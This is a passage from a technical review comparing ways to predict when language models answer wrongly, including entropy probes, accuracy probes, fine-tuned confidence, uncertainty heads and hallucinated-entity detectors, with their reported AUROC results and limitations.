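The entropy probes still performed worse than sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly, and worse than a version of P(True) that first shows the model ten of its own sampled answers. Kossen and colleagues recommend the probes as the best of the methods that need little compute, especially when nobody knows what questions users will ask.

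Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the better transfer. The first is their original argument that entropy is easier to read, and their probes did predict entropy more accurately than other probes predicted correctness. Orgad and colleagues' results support this, since their probes recognised questions with scattered answers far more easily than questions with one consistent wrong answer. The second is that accuracy probes learn features specific to the training data, such as a subject the model is good at, which are of little use elsewhere. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The set-up also made it easy for probes to learn such features, because Kossen and colleagues joined the hidden states of five adjacent layers for these comparisons, which gives a probe for Llama 2 7B 20,480 weights, and collected only 2,000 examples for the short-answer experiments.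 An accuracy probe with more data or fewer weights might have transferred better.

### Wrong answers that never vary

The main objection is that a model can be consistently wrong. If all ten sampled answers are New Haven when the correct answer is Hartford, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were Hartford. A perfect entropy probe would then assign the wrong answer the lowest possible risk.

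Kossen and colleagues don't discuss this case directly. They explain why entropy detects errors by assuming that a model's uncertainty is calibrated, so that a model that is certain is usually right. One reply is to claim only that entropy detects some kinds of error. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as detecting confabulations, a subset of hallucinations that are arbitrary and change from one attempt to the next. How much this weakens the claim depends on how many errors fall outside that subset.

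On some questions, a model's uncertainty barely separates wrong answers from right ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy than right ones on average (0.115 against 0.060), but entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.58, while correctness probes scored 0.77 to 0.92. Models learn the misconceptions from their training text and repeat them with confidence. TruthfulQA targets such errors, so the result is weak evidence of how common they are elsewhere.

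Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured them on ordinary trivia and science questions. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's most likely answer. They then built two test sets with the same number of errors, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only the rest. Across four models and two datasets, the AUROCs were:

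| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Accuracy probe, same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Accuracy probe, other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

The result in the first row is nearly true by definition. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the answers didn't vary, so a measure of variation could hardly do better than chance. The accuracy probes' results are more informative, since these probes also did worse on self-consistent errors but stayed well above chance. Tan and colleagues didn't test entropy probes, but a probe trained to imitate semantic entropy should have much the same trouble detecting these errors.

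How much self-consistent errors weaken semantic entropy depends on how common they are. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on the others. The overall AUROC would be about 0.78 if a quarter of the model's errors were self-consistent, and about 0.67 if half were. The share of self-consistent errors seems to rise with model size. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and found that larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors. This would make entropy a weaker signal on the models that people most want to use.

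Training a model to reason at length before answering may have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. He sampled eight answers to each problem and computed the chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

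where $n$ is the number of wrong answers to the problem and $n_a$ the number that give the particular wrong answer $a$. With four wrong answers, three of them identical, $C$ is 6/12, or 0.5. Switching reasoning on raised the average $C$ for both models on all five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, by a median of 0.13. On one set of maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter model went from 0.30 to 0.49.

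Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes got different problems wrong. Among the problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, reasoning still raised $C$ in all nine cases with enough problems to compare. A reasoning model therefore makes fewer errors, but the remaining errors vary less. Althoubi studied majority voting, not semantic entropy, but both depend on wrong answers disagreeing.

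Later work mostly addresses the objection by adding a second signal. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that many of Qwen3 4B's answers to trivia questions, both right and wrong, had an entropy of exactly zero. An accuracy probe gave these answers a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, sampled entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.844, the accuracy probe 0.888, and a small logistic regression on both scores 0.910.

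The combination doesn't always help. For Llama 3.2 3B on the same questions, it scored 0.863, while sampled entropy alone scored 0.884. Combining an accuracy probe with an entropy probe, which requires no sampling, beat both probes on TriviaQA for all four models. On BioASQ, it scored slightly below the better probe for all four. Someone who doesn't know in advance which probe will be better may still prefer the combination.

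The benefit can be larger when a system must keep its error rate low. Ministral 8B gets only half of the BioASQ questions right. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues tried to make it refuse enough risky questions to bring the error rate on the rest down to 15% or less. With entropy scores alone, it had to refuse almost every question. Adding the accuracy probe let the system reach a lower error rate. But an accuracy probe needs an answer key, so adding one gives up the main practical advantage of training on entropy.

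Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely make the same self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made one, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore have a second model read the first model's answer, train an accuracy probe on the second model's hidden states, and average its score with that of the first model's probe, using a weight tuned on separate data. On self-consistent errors from the training dataset, this raised the AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Even a second model with three billion parameters helped a little. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the tuning gave the first model's probe zero weight.

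### Re-tests and extensions

On the training task, newer models give accuracy probes a small lead. The experiments by Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues covered four models with three to eight billion parameters, with both probes reading the last token of the question. These are the average AUROCs:

| Dataset | Sampled semantic entropy | Entropy probe | Accuracy probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
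| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

Each model had only about 150 test questions per dataset, so small differences mean little. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 test questions per dataset and seven models. The order on trivia was similar, with sampling at 0.804, the accuracy probe at 0.771 and the entropy probe at 0.759. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the accuracy probe scored 0.679, sampling 0.663 and the entropy probe 0.628. Neither comparison tested the probes on a new task, where Kossen and colleagues found the entropy probe's advantage.

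*Semantic Self-Distillation* also extends the idea. An entropy probe compresses everything about the model's possible answers into one number. Phillips, Wu and their co-authors instead sample 32 answers to each training question, turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and train a small network to predict the whole distribution $q(z)$ of these vectors from the hidden state at the end of the question. They measure its spread as

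$$H_2 = -\log\int q(z)^2\,dz$$

which is low when the predicted answers sit close together and high when they are far apart. As an error detector this did worse than the simple entropy probe on trivia (0.708 against 0.759) and about the same on MMLU. But the distribution can also score a particular answer by how well it fits what the model was likely to say, which an entropy probe at the end of the question can't do.

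Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, builds entropy probes into an error detector for systems that look up documents before answering. The detector compares the predicted entropy before and after the parts of each layer thought to store the model's own knowledge, and treats a large change as a sign that the model is relying on that knowledge over the documents. Wang reports 3% to 10% better accuracy than an earlier detector without the probes.

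Work on longer text has moved towards training probes on factual correctness. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, a 2025 paper by Han, Band and colleagues, shares four authors with *Semantic Entropy Probes*. It trains probes on factuality and reports results comparable to those of methods that need many samples. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, probes trained on labelled names, dates and citations reached an AUROC of 0.90 on Llama 3.3 70B, against 0.71 for sampled semantic entropy. Semantic entropy is hard to apply to long answers because two answers can agree on most points and differ on one.

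The transfer claim did not hold up in a direct re-test. In *Shed-Hd*, Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of probe on Llama 3.2 1B and measured macro-F1, which averages how well a classifier identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Test dataset | Entropy probe, same dataset | Accuracy probe, same dataset | Entropy probe, new dataset | Accuracy probe, new dataset |
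|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.605 | 0.677 | 0.519 | 0.542 |
| TriviaQA | 0.645 | 0.703 | 0.622 | 0.655 |
| Jeopardy questions | 0.656 | 0.698 | 0.586 | 0.646 |

The accuracy probe scored higher in all six comparisons. The entropy probe's score fell slightly less on a new dataset, by about 0.06 on average compared with 0.08 for the accuracy probe, but it was still lower.

Most of the test's weaknesses put the entropy probe at a disadvantage. Macro-F1 depends on the cut-off, and the best cut-off for separating high from low entropy may not be the best for separating wrong answers from right ones. AUROC, which Kossen and colleagues used, doesn't depend on a cut-off. Vathul and colleagues also sampled only three answers to each training question, which would give much coarser entropy labels than ten. Their model is tiny, with an accuracy of 33% to 42% on these datasets. However, they used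 only the last layer, which should have favoured the entropy probe, because Kossen and colleagues' entropy probes for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B worked best in the last few layers and their accuracy probes worked best in earlier ones.

Training a detector on entropy alone may be another way to get better transfer. Vathul and colleagues' own detector is a small neural network that takes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each step of the answer, without any hidden states, and learns from correctness labels which patterns go with errors. On new datasets it scored 0.651, 0.668 and 0.679, higher than both probes each time. This gives some support to the idea that signs of uncertainty transfer between tasks better than other features do, even when the labels come from an answer key.

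Kossen and colleagues' evidence for a transfer advantage is still broader than the evidence against it. They found a consistent advantage across five models with up to 70 billion parameters. But those models date from 2023 and 2024, and the only direct re-test covered here used a single very small model, so it is unclear whether the advantage holds for current models.

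## The view that models must be trained to predict their own errors

Accuracy probes and entropy probes both use only what a frozen model already computes. A third view holds that to predict its own errors well, a model needs further training on examples of its right and wrong answers, or at least a classifier much richer than a weighted sum of one hidden state. Kadavath and colleagues did such training early on, when they trained their P(IK) head together with the whole model.

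Kapoor and colleagues argue that a language model would probably predict its own errors poorly without being trained to do so, because it learns to imitate human writing and most people are badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. A model that imitated them perfectly would copy their misplaced confidence. The later training that turns a model into a chatbot could help if it penalised overconfident answers, but that would also be a form of training on graded answers.

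They checked this by prompting Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models for their confidence, either as a percentage or with a version of P(True). More accurate models were not better calibrated. They were slightly better at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, but even the best prompted model did this much worse than the weakest fine-tuned model, Llama 2 7B.

### A thousand graded answers

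For training, Kapoor and colleagues drew about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets on topics such as school science, common sense, reading comprehension and maths. Each model answered the questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo marked the free-text answers against the reference. They then tested on the usual multiple-choice version of MMLU and on a new open-ended version, in which the model writes its answer without seeing any options. The six models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each.

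On multiple-choice questions, a small network on frozen features beat the prompts and the model's own answer probabilities. On open-ended questions, good results required both LoRA and the prompt that asks the model for a yes or no. Sampling ten answers gave good calibration but ranked answers poorly. The percentages the model stated ranked answers about as well as the weaker fine-tuned versions did, but they stayed badly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

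The training needed little data. Kapoor and colleagues repeated it with smaller sets, down to 200 examples. About 1,000 examples were enough to beat the baselines and worked almost as well as 20,000, with little further gain after about 5,000. A thousand graded answers can't teach a model the contents of 57 academic subjects, so the training must mostly make better use of what the model already computes. This is compatible with the view that hidden states already record whether an answer is right.

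The comparison is also somewhat unfair to frozen features because the small network used only the last layer. Kossen and colleagues found that accuracy probes worked best in earlier layers, so using an earlier layer might have narrowed the gap.

At each token of the answer, Kapoor and colleagues' penalty on drift compares the original model's next-token probabilities $p$ with the adapted model's probabilities $q$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

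$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{m_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t q_t \ln\frac{q_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_t + q_t)$$

The sums run over all possible tokens $t$. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and the adapted one gives each 0.5. The averages $m_t$ are 0.7 and 0.3, and the divergence is about 0.10.

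Each half of the formula resembles the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a simpler measure that compares $p$ and $q$ directly. The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. One order pushes the adapted model to spread its probability over everything the original model considered likely, and the other lets the adapted model settle on a single likely option. Kapoor and colleagues chose the symmetric version because it worked better than either order, not for theoretical reasons. The penalty improves calibration, presumably because it also stops the model from overfitting to the graded examples.

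### New subjects, formats and tasks

The training questions included almost nothing from the social sciences, but the fine-tuned models' confidence scores were about as good on MMLU's economics, government and sociology questions as on its other subjects. The fine-tuned models also gave lower confidence to unanswerable questions than the prompted models did.

Changing the format of the question was a harder test. A probe trained on multiple-choice questions did poorly on open-ended ones. LoRA with the prompt transferred much better. Even when trained only on multiple-choice questions, it beat a probe trained on open-ended ones.

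The training data contained no programming, so Kapoor and colleagues also tested the models on 62 easy coding problems. Compared with a prompt, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B and from 0.47 to 0.70 for its chat version. The increase from 0.57 to 0.80 for Llama 2 7B means little, because that model solved only two of the problems. Calibration carried over to code less well than ranking did, with the error falling from 70% to 21% for Mistral 7B but rising slightly for the other two models, to 56% and 46%.

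A fine-tuned model could score well just by learning which topics it tends to get wrong. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to someone who speaks only English but can recognise a foreign language by its sound and look up how often a friend makes mistakes in it. To test for this, they replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so that only the question could help predict the label. The resulting model did much worse than one trained on the real answers, so the model trained on real answers does more than judge the topic. But the model trained on wrong answers did about as well as the probe on frozen features, which suggests that much of what the probe detects could come from the question alone.

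### Whether people use the scores

Kapoor and colleagues also ran a study with 181 people, about 20 in each condition. Participants answered 60 multiple-choice MMLU questions. In most conditions they saw a language model's answer, and in some they also saw a confidence score. In the first version, participants accepted GPT-3.5's answers almost every time because the answers were usually right. Kapoor and colleagues then switched to the weaker Mistral 7B Instruct to give participants more reason to decide when to trust the model.

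When the scores came from the fine-tuned model, participants agreed with confident answers more often than with unconfident ones. Random scores had no such effect. The prompted model's scores clustered together, so they gave participants little information. One participant wrote that a confidence below 50% "made me very skeptical".

Average accuracy was about the same in all of these conditions, though, and the scores mainly helped the weakest participants. The study shows that people respond to informative confidence scores, but gives little evidence that the scores improve decisions overall. It may understate the benefit, because participants learned after each question whether they had been right and could work out how reliable the model was without scores. Kapoor and colleagues call the result preliminary.

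### A larger module on a frozen model

A richer classifier can also help without any change to the language model. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) attach an uncertainty head that is a small transformer, the same kind of network as the language model. The head scores individual claims in a long answer, such as the claim that a singer won 20 Grammy Awards.

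The uncertainty head uses attention weights rather than hidden states. Attention weights determine how much information each token takes from each earlier token. Each layer of a language model has several components that compute them, called attention heads (unrelated to uncertainty heads). For every token, the uncertainty head uses the weights that all the attention heads give to the few tokens just before it. Using two preceding tokens worked best for both models in the study. For Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, that is 2,048 weights per token. The uncertainty head also uses the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities.

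It processes these numbers in five steps:

1. A small network compresses each token's numbers into a shorter vector.
2. The head adds a marker showing whether the token belongs to the claim it is scoring.
3. One or two transformer layers combine information across the text.
4. The head averages the vectors of the claim's tokens.
5. A two-layer network turns the average into a probability that the claim is false.

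The head has about 10 million parameters, compared with seven billion in the language model, and adds about 5% to the time it takes to write and score an answer. The 5% doesn't include splitting the answer into claims, which Shelmanov and colleagues expect a small separate model to do with little compute.

GPT-4o produced the training labels. Mistral 7B Instruct first wrote texts about roughly 3,300 fairly famous people, and GPT-4o split the texts into 57,671 claims. It then labelled each claim as supported, unsupported, or, if the claim was too general to check, unknown. GPT-4o reasoned in writing before giving a one-word verdict, which produced much better labels than asking for the verdict straight away.

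Shelmanov and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random scoring gets a PR-AUC about equal to the share of false claims, so 0.3 is about chance level if 30% of claims are false, but about three times chance level if 10% are.

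Three of the rivals also learn from labels. One is Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. Lookback Lens is a logistic regression that measures how far the model attends to the prompt compared with its own text, and Factoscope combines hidden states with the way the likeliest tokens change from layer to layer. The best method without training was Claim Conditioned Probability, which discounts uncertainty that is only about wording. All the trained methods learned from biographies alone. These are the results for Mistral 7B:

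| Test topic | Random | Claim Conditioned Probability | Azaria and Mitchell | Lookback Lens | Factoscope | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (training topic) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
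| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The uncertainty head scored highest on every topic except landmarks. Its average over the seven new topics was 0.44, compared with 0.37 for Factoscope, 0.28 for Claim Conditioned Probability and 0.15 for random scores. That is a clear improvement, but on most new topics, more than half of the claims it flags would be true, averaged over all levels of recall. Adding training texts on the topics other than the test topic raised the scores by at most 0.02.

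Shelmanov and colleagues trained the head on Gemma 2 9B using English biographies and tested it on biographies in other languages. It scored 0.54 in Chinese and 0.44 in German, higher than every other method they compared, and tied with Lookback Lens at 0.58 in Russian.

The choice of inputs seems to matter as much as the design of the head. Shelmanov and colleagues trained the same head on several sets of inputs and tuned it separately for each. On biographies set aside for tuning, attention weights with token probabilities gave a PR-AUC of 0.642, hidden states alone gave 0.582, and all three together gave 0.589. Heads trained on hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those trained on attention weights could train for ten passes without overfitting. Shelmanov and colleagues think hidden states carry too much information about the topic,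 which is also one of Kossen and colleagues' explanations for why accuracy probes transfer badly.

These results support only part of the case for training. They suggest that a linear probe misses a lot of information about errors, but the language model stayed frozen throughout, so that information must already have been in its attention weights and token probabilities. GPT-4o also labelled the test claims, so the head's score may partly reflect how well it learned which claims GPT-4o tends to mark as wrong.

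### Flagging invented details as the model writes

A detector can't score a claim until the model has finished writing it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* trains detectors on smaller units, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations. These have clear boundaries in the text, so each token can be labeled and a system can react while the model is still writing.

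The study's prompts call for detailed answers about specialised topics, famous people, research with references and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, labelled each entity in the answers as supported, not supported or impossible to verify, and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. To check these labels, a person independently labelled 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude detected 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

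An entity's label covers all its tokens, although often only one is wrong. In "born in 2002", the mistake might be in the last two digits. A detector that has to score all the tokens as wrong would learn from misleading examples, so the training loss combines two terms:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_{s}\ell\Big(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the detector's probability that token $i$ belongs to a hallucinated entity, $y_i$ is the token's label, $y_s$ is the label of entity $s$, and $\ell$ is the logistic regression loss for a single example. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest, since most tokens are outside any entity. The first term covers every token. The second uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity, so it is low for a hallucinated entity when at least one token scores high, and low for a correct entity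 when all its tokens score low. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the detector learns from many examples early on and later from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

The researchers trained a linear probe on one layer near the end of the model and a second version that adds LoRA to the layers before it. For the two main models, they pooled about 25,000 labelled answers from five models. The table gives AUROCs, with the best of three methods that need no training (token entropy, perplexity and semantic entropy) for comparison.

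| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: best untrained | Linear | LoRA | Llama 3.3 70B: best untrained | Linear | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Maths problems | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

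LoRA scored 0.01 to 0.05 higher than the linear probe on every test. The linear probe already scored far higher than the untrained methods on long answers, so most of the improvement there came from the labels, and less came from changing the model. On the smaller model, the linear probe did worse than token entropy on trivia and worse than semantic entropy on maths. The trivia scores are probably too high for all methods, because the test included only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or incorrectly in all five.

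The training data contained no medical or maths questions. The maths result is surprising, since the detectors were trained only on entities and the researchers scored each solution by its most suspicious token. For the 70-billion-parameter model, LoRA's advantage over the linear probe was smallest on maths. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct solutions, the linear probe flagged 69% of the wrong ones and LoRA flagged 65%.

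The researchers also used LoRA to train the models to say yes or no when asked whether a sentence in their own answer contained a hallucination. This worked only slightly better than asking without this training, which gave AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. The researchers concede that tuning the prompt and the training together might have worked better. Their result goes against the findings of Kapoor and colleagues, whose best method included asking the model a question. The difference may come from the length of the text.

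The study also tested a system that stops and declines to answer as soon as any token's score passes 0.5. Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted 76% of the questions in SimpleQA, a hard factual test, and got 28% of those right. With the detector, it attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from about 21% to 10%. The researchers consider this loss of right answers too large and say their detectors aren't reliable enough for use in products. At a threshold that flags 10% of the correct entities, the best detectors still miss about 30% of the hallucinated ones in long answers. The detectors also aren't designed to catch errors in which every entity is real but the relation between them is false.

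### Training a model to state its uncertainty

A model can write an error score itself, rather than having a head output it. Models do this badly by default, but *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reason briefly about its answer and then write the probability that the answer is wrong. The training target comes from the model's own uncertainty, so the method combines this view with the previous one.

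First, they sample several answers to each training question and convert each into a vector that represents its meaning. They compute the similarity between every pair of vectors and arrange these numbers in a matrix, which they scale so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to one. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

If all the answers mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. If they fall into two unrelated groups of equal size, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Unlike semantic entropy, this measure doesn't require deciding which answers count as the same, so it can treat answers as partly similar.

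Second, they use Platt scaling to convert the entropy $H$ into a probability of error, $u^* = \sigma(AH + B)$. They fit the constants $A$ and $B$ to answers that GPT-4o mini has marked right or wrong.

Third, they train the model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The model reads the question and its answer, writes one or two sentences on why the answer might be right or wrong, and states an uncertainty $u$. The reward is

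$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\ |u - u^*|)$$

If the target is 0.30, stating 0.33 gives the maximum reward of 0.95 and stating 0.70 gives 0.60. The reward doesn't depend on the written reasoning, so any improvement in the reasoning is a by-product of getting the number right.

Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 18,000 trivia questions and questions people typed into Google. They compared their reward with an existing one based on the Brier score.

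| Method | Calibration error, training tasks | AUROC, training tasks | Calibration error, maths | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 42.0% | 0.519 | 32.2% | 0.538 |
| Prompt with reasoning | 34.2% | 0.662 | 22.3% | 0.622 |
| Trained with Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.834 | 33.3% | 0.669 |
| Trained with entropy reward | 7.2% | 0.815 | 3.2% | 0.667 |

Both kinds of training greatly improved the ranking on the training tasks, with the Brier reward slightly ahead. The entropy reward had a much lower calibration error, particularly on grade-school maths problems, which neither version had seen in training. An AUROC of 0.667 there is still weak. The model's stated uncertainty was about right on average, but it separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than a prompt with reasoning did.

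The entropy reward's slightly lower ranking on the training tasks may come from self-consistent errors, which have a low target $u^*$, so the training rewards the model for being confident in them. The Brier reward avoids this because it uses the correctness of each answer. The entropy reward's advantage in calibration may partly come from Platt scaling, since Jenane and colleagues did not rescale the scores of the Brier-trained model. They tested only one model and suggest trying more.

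### Training data, drift and rebuilding

Labeling answers to short questions costs little when the correct answer is known, and Kapoor and colleagues' result suggests that a thousand labels may be enough. Labeling long answers costs more. Shelmanov and colleagues paid about $100 to label one model's biographies and about $4,000 for all their use of commercial models. Checking entities with web search is also expensive. Training on short answers instead is a poor way to save money, because in the entity study a linear probe trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than one trained on long answers, however many trivia examples it had.

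The second drawback is drift, which affects only methods that change the model. The entity study measured it on Llama 3.1 8B by testing the adapted model on MMLU and by having GPT-4.1 compare its answers with the original model's. A score of 50% in that comparison means the answers were equally good.

| Version | Wins against original | MMLU accuracy | AUROC on long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (model unchanged) | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
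| LoRA, no penalty | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, weak penalty on next-word prediction | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, strong KL penalty | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The study's main LoRA results come from the version with the weak KL penalty, whose answers lost about two thirds of the comparisons. A strong KL penalty, which keeps the adapted model's word probabilities close to the original's, removed this loss of quality and lowered the AUROC by only 0.004. Drift therefore seems avoidable, at least on this model, but a detection score for a LoRA version means little without a check on its answer quality.

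Another solution, used by Jenane and colleagues, is to switch the LoRA matrices on only after the model has written its answer, so the answer can't change. But the model must then process the answer a second time, and in their case also write a short reflection, so the system can't warn the user or stop the model while it is writing.

The third drawback is that a head or a set of LoRA matrices works only with the model it was trained on. An uncertainty head that reads attention weights is built for a particular number of layers and attention heads, and even a new model of the same shape may use them differently. Shelmanov and colleagues have released ready-to-use heads for several Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2 models, but training each one took about 150 GPU-hours on average, including the search for good settings. The labels may be easier to reuse, since the entity study found that answers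 from one model can be used to train a detector for another. Kapoor and colleagues suggest using one strong fine-tuned model to score the answers of many others, including those available only through an API.

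## The view that probes read the question instead of the model's knowledge

A probe can learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong without detecting whether the model knows a particular answer. Kapoor and colleagues found evidence of this in a control experiment, where a model fine-tuned with only the question did about as well as a probe on frozen features. Sceptics think that recognising such kinds of question explains much of the published scores.

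Suppose a model gets 80% of science questions and 20% of history questions right, and a test has 100 of each. A probe that detects only the subject gives every science answer a score of 0.8 and every history answer 0.2. There are 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, which makes 10,000 pairs:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | History | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | Right answer |
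| Science | Science | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | Tie |
| History | History | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | Tie |
| History | Science | 20 × 20 = 400 | Wrong answer |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (6,400 + 1,600)/10,000, or 0.80. The scores are perfectly calibrated. But every history answer gets the same score, so the AUROC within history is 0.5, and the probe can't help someone who asks only about history tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

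### Three clues in the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe three main shortcuts of this kind in datasets of short factual questions.

Some datasets have incomplete answer keys. ParaRel's only accepted answer to "What field does Daniel Bernoulli work in?" is physics, although Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that correctly answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. If many questions about people's fields have this flaw, a probe can score well by predicting an error whenever a question asks for someone's field. The dataset Mintaka mostly avoids the problem by adding details that leave only one answer, for example by asking which director of *Goodfellas* also studied at New York University.

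A probe can also use the question's subject to predict whether the answer is correct. ParaRel covers 31 subject areas, and Llama 3 8B gets nearly everything right in some and nearly everything wrong in others. A probe that learns this pattern will predict that a model weak in history will get a question about Abraham Lincoln wrong, even if the model usually answers questions about him correctly.

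The format of the question matters too, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right and almost no open-ended ones. On Mintaka, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions but only 40% of questions that asked for a number.

Seo and colleagues also object to tests that ask whether a model can recognise unanswerable questions, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The correct label is the same for every model, whatever the model knows, so the test measures reading comprehension. By this argument, Kapoor and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models are less confident on unanswerable questions is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

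### Subtracting the question's share

To estimate how much of a probe's score comes from such clues, Seo and colleagues divide the information in a hidden state into a question side, $s_Q$, and a model side, $s_M$. The question side includes anything that would be the same for any model, such as the subject. The model side includes whether this particular model has the knowledge it needs. They assume that the two contributions roughly add up, so that

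$$A(\phi(s_M)) \approx A(\phi(s_Q, s_M)) - A(\phi(s_Q))$$

where $\phi$ is a classifier and $A$ is its score, such as AUROC.

Nobody can split a hidden state into these two parts, so they estimate the question-only score, $A(\phi(s_Q))$, from the question text. They turn each question into a vector using sBERT, a text-embedding model with only 22.7 million parameters, and train a small neural network to predict from that vector whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. The network's score is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). It uses none of Llama's hidden states, and sBERT is probably too small to store many of the answers. They then train the same kind of network on Llama's hidden state just before the answer and subtract the AQE from that network's score.

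They did this on the original datasets and on versions with fewer shortcuts. For Mintaka, they removed yes-or-no and number questions and tested on subjects missing from the training data. For HotpotQA, whose questions usually require two facts, they removed questions that compare two options. ParaRel and Explain, a set of requests for long explanations, were tested on new subjects. These are the AUROCs:

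| Dataset | Version | Question only (AQE) | Probe | Difference | One-word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | Original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 | 0.721 |
| Mintaka | Fewer shortcuts | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 | 0.755 |
| HotpotQA | Original | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.122 | 0.777 |
| HotpotQA | Fewer shortcuts | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 | 0.738 |
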